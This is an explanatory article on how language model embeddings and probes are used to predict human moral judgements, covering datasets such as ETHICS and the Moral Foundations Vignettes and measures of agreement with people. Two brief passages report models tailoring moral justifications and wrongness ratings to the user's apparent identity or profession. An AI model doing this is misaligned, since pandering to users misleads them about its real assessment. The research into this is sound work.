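# Language model embeddings of situations for machine moral judgement

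## How a described situation becomes a vector and a moral score

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the vector for a word or sentence is called its embedding. Since about 2019, researchers have used embeddings to study moral judgement. They give a model a short description of a situation, which psychologists call a vignette, and try to predict from its embedding which moral concern the situation raises or how wrong people would find it.

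Researchers study whether the vector contains moral information, whether the model uses that information to produce an answer, and whether the resulting judgement agrees with people's. A vector can contain a lot of information that the model never uses, and even when a model uses moral information consistently, it can still disagree with most people.

### From a sentence to a vector

The model first splits a sentence such as "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence has about nine, since English tokens mostly correspond to whole words, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook on language processing. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and adds information about the token's position. BERT, a widely studied model from 2018, has a vocabulary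 of 30,000 tokens and uses 768 numbers for each token, according to *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). At this stage, the table entry for "shoots" is the same whether the farmer holds a gun or a camera.

*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a design in which the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer changes a token's vector in two steps. First, attention computes a weighted sum of information from the tokens it can access, giving more weight to those that better match the current token, and adds the result to the vector. A small neural network then takes the updated vector as input and adds its output to that vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state for "barn" contains some information about the farmer, the shot and the stranger. It is now a contextual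 embedding, a vector that depends on the surrounding words.

The type of model determines which words can affect a token's hidden state. In BERT, these include words on both sides of the token. In generative models, the kind behind chatbots, they include only the token itself and earlier ones. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". At the word "it", a generative model cannot yet use "tired" or "wide" to determine whether "it" means the chicken or the road. Similarly, in the farmer example, the hidden state for "shoots" cannot reflect the stranger, the barn or any excuse that comes later in the sentence, and only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole description.

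The model now has one vector per token, but a moral score for the sentence requires a single vector. Pooling produces it by taking the mean of the token vectors, the largest value at each vector position, or the vector of a special token that BERT places in front of every input. With generative models, a common choice is the last token's vector, which Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) use in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) takes the mean over all tokens separately at each of 16 layers, so one sentence yields 16 candidate vectors of 2,048 numbers each. A sentence's embedding therefore depends on the model, the layer and the pooling rule.

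### Word vectors, sentence encoders and hidden states

The oldest method still in use gives each word one fixed vector. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains how Word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from the words that occur near each word, so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words gives a vector for the sentence. This takes little compute and often works well enough, but it discards word order. "A farmer shoots a stranger" and "A stranger shoots a farmer" have the same average, although they swap the shooter and the victim.

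Contextual models take word order into account, but their raw output does not always make a good sentence vector. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared several methods on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation between the computed similarity scores and the human ratings was 0.29 for the vector of BERT's special [CLS] token and 0.55 for the mean of BERT's token vectors. Averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method, gave 0.61.

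Reimers and Gurevych addressed this with Sentence-BERT, which became the standard example of a sentence encoder, a model trained to produce one useful vector per sentence. During training, the same network processes two sentences separately and pools each into a vector. A classifier then uses both vectors and the difference between them to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the model on about a million such pairs, and the correlation rose to 0.75. The labels don't concern morality, so the model learned any moral information in the vectors as part of general meaning.

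Large generative models are the third source of vectors. Their hidden states are trained to predict the next token, not to summarize sentences. But these models are far larger than BERT and were trained on far more text, and a researcher can inspect every layer. They can also answer questions about the situation, so a researcher can compare the vector with the answer. BERT and its relatives do not normally generate text, so they don't allow this comparison.

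### Similarity and projection

Suppose that vectors had two numbers instead of hundreds, and that a model assigned one situation the vector a = (7, 1) and another b = (7, −1). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

a · b = 7 × 7 + 1 × (−1) = 48

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √50, or about 7.07, for both. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths:

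cos(a, b) = 48 / (√50 × √50) = 0.96

The division removes the effect of length. Doubling a to (14, 2) doubles the dot product to 96 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Cosines between raw hidden states can be misleading. Jurafsky and Martin note that in the last layer of BERT and similar models, even two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1, largely because a few coordinates with very large values dominate the calculation. The usual correction is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before comparing vectors.

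Projection measures how far a vector reaches along a chosen line. If v is a vector of length 1 that points along the line, the projection of a is the dot product v · a. With v = (0, 1), situation a scores 1 and situation b scores −1, so their scores have opposite signs even though their cosine similarity is close to 1.

The choice of v affects what the score measures. With v = (0.6, 0.8) instead, a scores 5.0 and b scores 3.4, so a threshold of 4.2 still separates them. But a third situation at (9, −1), which has the same second number as b and a larger first number, scores 4.6 and falls on a's side. If the second number measured wrongness and the first measured talk of weapons, this score would mix the topic of the text with the morality of the act. Real coordinates seldom have such clear meanings, which makes this kind of mixture harder to notice.

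### Three ways to get a judgement

The first way is to train a linear probe. A researcher collects descriptions with human labels, computes their vectors, and fits a weight for every coordinate so that the weighted sum predicts the label. The language model stays unchanged, whereas fine-tuning may also alter the model's own weights, in which case the result describes the altered model. If the probe predicts the labels of descriptions it was not fitted on, the vectors contain information that goes with those labels and that a weighted sum can pick up. However, the probe may rely on a few revealing words, and its success does not show whether the model ever uses the same information. With few training examples, a probe can also classify well while its weights remain noisy. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training examples, so Reblitz-Richardson retrained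 each one on 200 resamples of the data to check whether the weights were stable.

The second way is to project the vector on a moral direction. A simple way to find this direction, which Yu and colleagues use, is to average the vectors of one group of descriptions, subtract the average of a contrasting group, and scale the difference to length 1. In the two-number example, if (7, 1) were the average for acts that people condemn and (7, −1) the average for acts that they accept, the direction would be (0, 1). A probe's weights also form a direction, but subtraction leaves far less room for fitting accidental patterns in the data. The resulting direction can still reflect any difference between the two groups, including topic or sentence length. Projection gives a graded score, which suits judgements that come in degrees, but somebody has to use human judgements to set the boundary between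 right and wrong.

The model can also answer in words. Researchers add a question such as "Is this wrong?" to the description and read the reply, or the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". This works because answers often follow questions in the training text, and because developers train models further on instructions and replies. The answer is the most direct evidence of what the whole system does, and researchers can compare it with people's answers to the same question, but it is weak evidence of what happens inside the model. A model may reproduce the wording of moral talk without any stable organisation of moral concepts behind it, which Yu and colleagues call "moral mimicry". They point to earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

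Steering tests whether a direction in the model's hidden states affects its answers. While the model is processing the input, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to a hidden state, h′ = h + αv, and checks whether the output changes. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets which way it goes. If pushing along a supposed "care" direction makes the model's answers express more concern about suffering, and pushing the other way makes them express less, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour, which no probe can demonstrate. This effect does not prove that the model relies on that direction without steering.

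### What the score is a score of

Most of the labels in this field come from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other social psychologists developed. According to BYU-Idaho's *Moral Foundations Theory*, Haidt gave questionnaires about right and wrong to people in a variety of cultures, and five dimensions emerged. Care concerns the suffering of others. Fairness covers justice, rights and reciprocity. Loyalty means standing by one's group, and authority means respect for legitimate rank and order. Sanctity, or purity, underlies the idea of the body as a temple that immoral acts can defile, according to Scientific American's *Morality and Political Psychology*. Later versions add liberty, the objection to oppression, so some studies use five categories and others use six. The theory also predicts two clusters, with care and fairness protecting individuals and loyalty, authority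 and sanctity binding groups together.

Some psychologists reject the list and reduce moral judgement to the perception that somebody is harming somebody else. The evidence that Yu and colleagues review lies between the two positions, since studies often find several dimensions but also find that they are correlated. Reblitz-Richardson calls the choice of the theory pragmatic because it supplies a manageable set of categories, and that seems the right way to treat it. The farmer example shows the theory's limits, because shooting a stranger clearly falls under care, but the farmer's claim to defend his property does not obviously fit any of the five categories.

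A program can analyse the morality of a text at three levels. The first is detecting whether the text is about morality at all, which separates the shooting from "A farmer paints the door of his barn". Reblitz-Richardson considers this a low bar. The second is naming the moral concern. In *Contextualized moral inference* (Xie, Hirst and Xu, 2020), a program had to infer from text alone that telling someone's secret is a matter of loyalty. The third is judging whether the act is right or wrong.

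A classifier that perfectly identifies the moral foundation a situation involves may still be unable to judge whether the act is right or wrong. Comforting a patient and neglecting one both involve the foundation of care, but they receive opposite verdicts. People who agree on the foundation can also disagree about the verdict. In *Moral Judgment*, Haidt describes progressives as understanding fairness as equality and conservatives as understanding it as proportion.

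### Similar words, opposite verdicts

The central difficulty for embeddings arises at the third level. "A farmer shoots a stranger waving at his child" and "A farmer shoots a stranger aiming at his child" differ in only one word of nine, but most people would call the first act murder and many would excuse the second. Averaging fixed word vectors places the two sentences only a ninth as far apart as "waving" and "aiming". A contextual model can do better, because the changed word also affects the vectors of other tokens, but training for general similarity of meaning still tends to place two such sentences close together. Meanwhile, "A man poisons his neighbour's well" shares only "a" and "his" with the first sentence, but most people would judge the act in much the same way.

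Pooling makes this harder because it compresses the description before anyone has specified which details matter. Reimers and Gurevych found a related problem when comparing arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two passages counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. On a topic absent from training, Sentence-BERT's correlation with human ratings was about 0.07 lower than that of an ordinary BERT, which processed both passages together and could compare them word by word.

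A direction can still separate situations whose vectors are close together, as the right direction did with (7, 1) and (7, −1). For the farmer, the model has to encode the difference between waving and aiming in the vector, and the probe or direction has to respond to that difference more than to the shooting that both sentences share. Mistakes by the program of Xie and colleagues suggest how this can fail. It classified "Holding back snide comments you have for a team member" as unfriendly behaviour, where people had seen cooperation, even though the text mentioned both the snide comments and holding them back. Researchers look for such failures with minimal edits, small changes of wording that show whether a judgement follows the change in meaning.

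## Choosing the human judgements and the measure of agreement

To check whether a vector separates the farmer who shoots a waving stranger from the farmer who shoots a stranger taking aim, a researcher needs people's judgements of both acts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing evaluations mostly test whether a model can match human judgements on curated scenarios. The result of such a test depends heavily on who answered which question and on the formula that compares their answers with the model's.

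### What people are asked

Many studies use ratings of how wrong an act is. These give a graded target, so murder can score worse than lying. But a scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong" cannot record kindness, and serious acts get similar ratings near the top. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) collected ratings from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave killing an average of 99.5, so a massacre could score at most 0.5 points higher. Ratings of less serious acts also changed with the profession that the user had mentioned earlier in the conversation.

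Asking which moral concern an act violates gives a category instead, with no information about how bad the act is.

Blame is a judgement about a person and wrongness is a judgement about an act, so ratings of the two can differ. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a news report about a fatal crash and asked separately how much the driver was to blame and how far the driver had caused the death, each from 1 to 10. GPT-4 averaged 8.30 for blame and 9.32 for causing the death, while Chinese participants in an earlier experiment had averaged 7.42 and 7.22. The model therefore differed from people by 0.9 points on blame and 2.1 points on causing the death.

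Online forums provide looser judgements of blame. On Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, users describe their own conflicts, and commenters support or blame them. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, relabelled these verdicts "acceptable" and "unacceptable". This is convenient but slightly changes what is measured, since people can be within their rights and still behave like jerks.

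Researchers can also ask for choices instead of ratings. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better, given one act by each. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and give more points for beating a highly rated opponent than a low-rated one. Choices avoid the problem that people use number scales differently, but they only show how the acts compare with each other. The act in the middle of the ranking may be good, bad or neutral, depending on the other acts in the set.

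### Three widely used collections

Psychologists published the Moral Foundations Vignettes in 2015 because the field had no validated set of scenarios covering the full range of moral concerns. The set contains 132 short descriptions of behaviour, each meant to violate a particular moral foundation. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, which used 21 of them, gives as examples a boy jumping a queue because his friend works there (fairness), an employee undermining the boss's ideas in front of others (authority), and a morgue worker eating pizza off a dead body (purity). Raters score each act from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong), so each vignette has two labels, its foundation and its average wrongness. Researchers grouped the vignettes whose wrongness ratings rise and fall together and found eight groups, which correspond to the six foundations with care split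 into three.

The vignettes have similar sentence structure and complexity and avoid references to particular social groups, according to *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*. A probe on their embeddings therefore cannot separate the foundations by sentence length or style, though it can still use subject matter, since bosses appear in authority items and corpses in purity items. The set contains only violations, so it cannot be used to test whether a score separates good acts from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues took 94 of their 229 acts from the set and had to add acts of extreme virtue and extreme wrong from elsewhere. The items were also written for Americans. In one, the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans, and the Polish study replaced him with a Polish ambassador in Germany.

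*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples built to test language models. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the scenarios, although about half of those on commonsense morality came from Reddit. Several workers then relabelled each example, and the researchers removed examples with low agreement. The contributors were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

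ETHICS has five parts, and their labels mean quite different things:

| Part | What the model must predict |
|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something |
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable |
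| Virtue ethics | Whether a character shows a given trait, such as honesty |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it |

The last part hardly concerns right and wrong. For example, learning that one has cancer is unpleasant, but nobody has acted badly. In the commonsense part, the label for acceptable acts means only "not clearly wrong", so it covers kind, neutral and slightly dubious acts. The labels also apply to ordinary circumstances, so breaking into a building counts as wrong even though a firefighter may have good reason to do it. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ by a small edit and have opposite labels. In one pair, Eric either holds the lift for a running man or presses the button that closes the door.

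*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) records norms as free text. Annotators read a situation, such as asking someone at the gym to stop talking to you, and write "rules of thumb" that apply to it. Each rule joins a judgement ("It is okay") to an action. The rules describe what people expect of one another without prescribing what is right, and rules for the same situation can conflict. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) used about 30,000 of the situations, all originally from r/AmITheAsshole, and found that many had few rules, which mostly supported one side. It had to create rules for the other side by swapping judgement words for their opposites. Each judgement applies only to the action named in its rule, so a researcher who wants a verdict on the whole situation must still decide which rule takes precedence.

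### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's label matches the human one. It suits categories and yes-or-no verdicts, but it should be compared with a baseline. In the forum data that Russo and colleagues collected, 63% of the verdicts cleared the poster, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would be 63% accurate. Accuracy can also measure whether a model ranks items as people do. For the pleasantness pairs in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues counted how often the model gave the higher score to the scenario that people preferred.

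Ratings on a scale need other measures of agreement. Here, h is the average human rating of an act, m is the model's rating of the same act, h̄ and m̄ are their means over all acts, and n is the number of acts.

Pearson correlation: r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Mean absolute error: MAE = Σ|m − h| / n

R squared: R² = 1 − Σ(h − m)² / Σ(h − h̄)²

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the model's ratings and the human ratings follow a rising or falling straight line, whatever its slope. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two ratings of each act, in points on the scale. R squared compares the model's squared errors with those of a baseline that gives every act the average human rating. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if the model does only as well as the baseline, and negative if it does worse.

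Suppose that people rate five acts −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Both means are 0. The products of the paired ratings add up to 8 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 8 = 20, and the squares add up to 10 for people and 40 for the model:

r = 20 / √(10 × 40) = 1

MAE = (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2

R² = 1 − (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 10 = 0

The same ratings therefore score perfectly on one measure and zero on another. Some papers report R squared after fitting a line to the model's ratings, or square the correlation. Either method would give 1 here, so a reader needs to know which version a paper used. A constant shift also leaves the correlation unchanged. If a model's ratings were all 1 higher than the human ratings, the correlation would still be 1, although the model would rate as neutral the act that people rated −1.

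When people choose among several answers, a researcher can compare the whole distribution of answers. One simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for example, bilingual students answered a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley threatens several people. Of the students, 26.9% chose to push a man into the trolley's path, 34% to flip a switch and 39.2% to do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch. If that answer counts as 100% of a model's distribution, the model's distance from the students is (0.269 + 0.66 + 0.392) / 2 = 0.66.

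Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, multiplies each human share by the logarithm of its ratio to the model's share and adds up the results. It is infinite here because the model's share is zero for two answers that people chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms and is about 0.45 for the trolley answers.

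### Disagreement and the human ceiling

An act that 51% of people condemn gets the same majority label as one that 99% condemn. ETHICS mostly avoids this problem by discarding disputed items, as does its Japanese counterpart, *JETHICS* (2025). The remaining labels are cleaner, but a model's score on them measures only how well it handles easy cases.

Russo and colleagues kept the disputed cases and compared distributions of answers. Their set has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then measured the gap between the share of people's judgements that were "acceptable" and the model's share. The gap averaged 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models. Pooling the answers of several models reduced it to 0.22. The models matched people's judgements well where nearly everyone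 agreed. In the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models, which often gave the same answer, usually "acceptable", almost every time they were asked about a dilemma.

If exactly half the population accepts an act, the shares who accept it in two random groups of 32 people will differ by about 0.10 on average through chance alone, so zero is not a realistic target for that gap. A model that always answers "acceptable" will be off by about 0.50. The OpenAI models' gaps were much closer to 0.50 than to 0.10.

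This limit is an example of the human ceiling, the best agreement a model could reach given how much people disagree. For individual yes-or-no judgements the ceiling is easy to see. If 70% of people call an act wrong, no single answer can match more than 70% of them. For correlations it depends on how many raters the researcher averages. Let V be the variance of the true average ratings across acts, W the variance between people rating the same act, and k the number of raters per act:

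ceiling = √(V / (V + W/k))

If V and W are both 4, the ceiling is 0.71 with one rater per act and 0.98 with the average of 25 raters. A correlation of 0.71 would therefore be the best possible result in a study with one rater per act, but well below the ceiling in a study with 25. Since the true averages are unknown, researchers usually estimate the ceiling by splitting the raters into two random halves and correlating the halves' averages. If that correlation is 0.80, the standard correction for using only half the raters gives 2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80) = 0.89, and the ceiling is the square root of 0.89, or 0.94.

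The choice of items also affects the ceiling. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three annotators sorted acts into five levels, from extreme wrong to extreme virtue, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. People agree this well when a set runs from grave crimes to self-sacrifice. But when the same team asked 25 people to compare someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to someone with two minor virtues, opinions were divided, while all ten models favoured the same profile.

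Asking one model the same question repeatedly does not reproduce the disagreement found among people. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found that separate runs of the older GPT-3.5 gave almost identical answers to some nuanced moral and political questions. A score read from an embedding does not vary at all, because the same text always produces the same vector. To capture disagreement, a researcher has to train the probe on the share of people who gave each answer.

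### Whose judgements

High agreement among raters can simply mean that the raters are alike. Besides ETHICS, a major source of training labels is the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.75 million judgements used to train the moral-judgement model Delphi. Most of those judgements came from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Forum verdicts come from whoever chose to comment. A probe trained on any of these labels learns the views of that group, and testing it on more labels from the same group will not reveal this limitation.

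The language model adds a bias of its own, since its vectors reflect the text it learned from. UMass Amherst (2026) describes research in which language models portrayed people in less Western, less industrialised nations as less morally concerned than they are. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that models' judgements align well with people's when the questions are in some languages and poorly when they are in others.

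Researchers can correct part of this by collecting labels locally, as was done for the Dutch and Polish versions of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Translation alone would have kept details specific to the United States, such as the American ambassador in one vignette.

### Duplicates and memorised scenarios

A test is fair only if its scenarios differ from those the probe was trained on. Suppose 60 of 200 test items are near-copies of training items, and a probe gets all 60 right but only 70% of the other 140. Its score is (60 + 98) / 200 = 79%, nine points higher than its accuracy on new scenarios. Embeddings make this problem worse because near-copies have nearly the same vector, so a probe that has fitted one will usually give the other the same label.

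This mistake is easy to make with several collections. Social Chemistry 101 can have many rules for one situation, so a random split of the rules can put the same situation in both the training and test sets. Vignette sets often vary one story by changing an intention or an outcome. Even separate collections can overlap, since parts of Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS come from Reddit, as do the dilemmas of Russo and colleagues. The usual remedy is to assign each situation, with all its variants, to either training or testing, and then search for pairs of similar situations split between the two sets.

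Keeping the probe's data clean does not help if the language model learned from the scenarios and their published ratings. Russo and colleagues took posts from the second half of 2024, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them without the forum's typical language, and then asked the same model three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from the forum. They kept the 7.2% that it never recognised. This filter is strict, but a model could have memorised a post's verdict without recognising where the post came from. The remaining posts may also be unusual. Chu and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by writing a new crash scenario and collecting new human ratings for it. People and GPT-4 again judged the machine driver more harshly than the human one, so memorisation of the published experiments cannot fully explain that bias.

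### A correlation of 0.95 and its critics

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from five published papers on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The scenarios included yelling at a server and saving someone from being hit by a car. Before the test, they showed the model 16 other scenarios from one of the papers. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings, a result that became a reference point for later studies. In the one dataset they broke down by gender and age, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for every group. They also checked for memorised scenarios.

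Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgements may be especially easy to predict because they depend so much on visible features, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. The exceptions fit that explanation because they set one moral concern against another. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Agreement also varies with the task. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight experiments with four models and found that alignment with people differed between experiments.

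When a set mixes good and bad acts, a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even if the model gets the finer distinctions wrong. Suppose people rate three bad acts −4, −3 and −2 and three good acts 2, 3 and 4. A model that reverses the order within each group, giving −2, −3, −4 and 4, 3, 2, still reaches a correlation of 0.86.

Matthew Grizzard, some of whose scenarios Dillion and colleagues had used, later led a study that compared the ratings of GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o with those of 940 people for 60 situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. One model used only nine distinct values and the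 other 16, compared with 57 for the human averages, and some situations that people saw as very different received identical scores.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, retested 30 of Dillion's scenarios on newer models, mainly as the starting point for a test of rewording. The first nine on their list, in the original sense, show the same pattern for GPT-4o-mini:

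| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Stops his wife from leaving home or seeing others | −3.00 | −3.98 |
| Breaks a wounded combatant's hand to get information | −2.30 | −3.94 |
| Houses a sick sister's five children for a year | 3.40 | 3.89 |
| Closes the lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Copies a classmate's answers in a final exam | −2.24 | −3.80 |
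| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Turns down a well-paid job at a weapons maker on principle | 2.40 | 3.86 |
| Drives an hour out of the way to take a friend to work | 3.14 | 3.78 |

The correlation over these nine acts is 0.99, but the model's ratings are all more extreme than people's, with a mean absolute error of 1.1 points. Among the five bad acts alone, the correlation drops to 0.48. That figure is based on very few items, but the table shows why it is lower. People rate imprisoning one's wife 0.76 points worse than cheating in an exam, while the model's ratings of the two differ by only 0.18. Ratings of these acts also varied far more between people (standard deviations of 1.2 to 2.0) than between the model's repeated answers (below 0.2).

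A good argument for correlation is that a moral rating scale has no natural unit, and nothing makes −4 the correct number for cruelty. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly scored their models of well-being on order alone. They used a utility function, which assigns a number to how good a situation is, and its meaning doesn't change if all its values are multiplied by a positive number or increased by a constant. The argument is even stronger for a projection onto a moral direction, whose size depends on the arbitrary scale of the model's vectors. A simple correction can also remove much of the error. In the table, multiplying the model's ratings by 0.71 and adding 0.16 reduces the mean absolute error from 1.1 to 0.3.

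The reply has limits. Researchers need human ratings to find those two numbers, and should test them on acts that weren't used to fit them. Rescaling also can't separate two situations with the same score. And a model may give some concerns more weight than people do, and others less. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* had models choose whom a driverless car should spare, and measured how much each characteristic raised a group's chance of being spared. The effect of obeying the law was 0.8 for most GPT-4o models and 0.4 for people, but the effect of age was only 0.2 for the models and 0.5 for people. Halving every effect would match the human figure for obeying the law but widen the gap for age.

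The small spread in a model's answers can also distort comparisons. In the crash study by Chu and colleagues, people blamed the machine and its manufacturer 0.50 points more than the human driver, and GPT-4 blamed them 0.71 points more, which is a similar difference. But psychologists often divide a difference by the standard deviation of the answers, which gives an effect of 0.27 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4's answers varied so little.

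Correlation is a reasonable first measure for a graded moral score, as long as it comes with the mean absolute error on the human scale and separate correlations for good acts and for bad acts. A probe trained directly on ratings should match their scale, so R squared on the raw ratings is a fair test of it.

### Comparison with brain scans

Brain activity can also serve as the human standard, in place of ratings. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) compared models' hidden states with functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scans came from a 2013 experiment in which people read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated them from 1 to 4. They fitted a regression to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from a model's hidden states. Their "brain score" is the correlation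 between predicted and real activity on scans left out of the fitting.

Without further training, the average score was 0.22 for a large version of BERT, 0.17 for the related model RoBERTa and 0.27 for DeBERTa, also related. The team then fine-tuned the models on ETHICS, on the scans, or on both, to see whether their vectors would become more like the brain data. The scores did not improve significantly. DeBERTa's, for example, went from 0.271 to 0.273 after training on both. Adding the scans to the training didn't raise accuracy on ETHICS either.

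As a control, the researchers also scored the models on brain regions involved in vision, where they expected moral training to bring no gain. The models scored no better in the other regions than in these controls. The modest correlations are therefore weak evidence of any resemblance specific to moral judgement, although the study covered only small models and one set of scans.

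## Predicting moral categories from sentence embeddings

Given labelled situations and a measure of agreement, a researcher can try to predict a situation's moral category from its embedding alone. Xie and colleagues did this in 2020 with about 700 vignettes. Their procedure is still a useful template because it needs little data.

### The procedure on three sets of vignettes

The vignettes came from three psychology studies. The set by Chadwick and colleagues has 500 short descriptions of behaviour, each a positive or negative example of honesty, loyalty, friendliness, charitableness or cooperativeness, giving ten categories. The set by McCurrie and colleagues has 69 descriptions of YouTube clips that show violations of the five moral foundations. The third set is the 132 Moral Foundations Vignettes by Clifford and colleagues. Xie and colleagues left out violations of liberty, so their classifiers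 sorted fewer than 132 of these vignettes into five foundations.

The first step was to turn each vignette into a vector. The main representation came from a frozen Sentence-BERT, meaning that the researchers did not change its weights. They added four weaker representations for comparison:

- the average of the GloVe vectors of all the words
- the GloVe vector of the main verb alone, since some acts, such as killing, are wrong in most contexts
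- the average distance of the words from typical words for each moral foundation, taken from a moral dictionary
- the average of people's ratings of how pleasant, arousing and dominant each word feels

If the verb alone predicts the category as well as the Sentence-BERT vector does, the rest of the sentence adds nothing useful for this task.

The researchers then split each set into five parts, trained a classifier on four of them and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They tried four standard classifiers, of which logistic regression usually did best. It is a linear probe that gives each category c its own weights w and constant b, and converts the weighted sums for a vector x into probabilities:

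P(c) = exp(w_c · x + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · x + b_k)

The classifier predicts the category with the highest probability. For vectors of 768 numbers and five categories, it has 5 × 769 = 3,845 adjustable numbers, far more than there are vignettes. Standard software therefore penalises large weights, which limits how closely the classifier can fit chance patterns in the training data.

These are the accuracies with logistic regression:

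| Representation | Chadwick | Clifford | McCurrie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 51.8% | 65.8% | 49.2% |
| Main verb | 34.3% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| Averaged word vectors | 13.2% | 32.3% | 38.0% |
| Distance from moral words | 8.4% | 32.3% | 38.0% |
| Emotion ratings | 8.0% | 23.3% | 38.0% |

Averaging the embeddings of all the words did much worse than using only the verb's, probably because the average mixes "cheats" or "yells" with words such as "man" and "his".

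### Chance level and the size of the lead

Xie and colleagues give chance as 10% for all three sets. That is correct for the ten Chadwick categories, but random guessing among five categories is correct 20% of the time, and always naming the most common category can do better. On the McCurrie set, three very different representations scored exactly 37.95%, most likely because the classifier found nothing useful in any of them and gave every vignette the most common label. If so, Sentence-BERT beat this baseline by 11 points, or about eight vignettes. The two scores of 32.3% on the Clifford set suggest a similar baseline there, which would make Sentence-BERT's 65.8% about twice the baseline, rather than more than six times the reported 10% chance.

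The paper also states that most of the models did substantially better than chance. But on the Chadwick set, three of the five representations averaged between 9% and 13% across the four classifiers, which is roughly chance.

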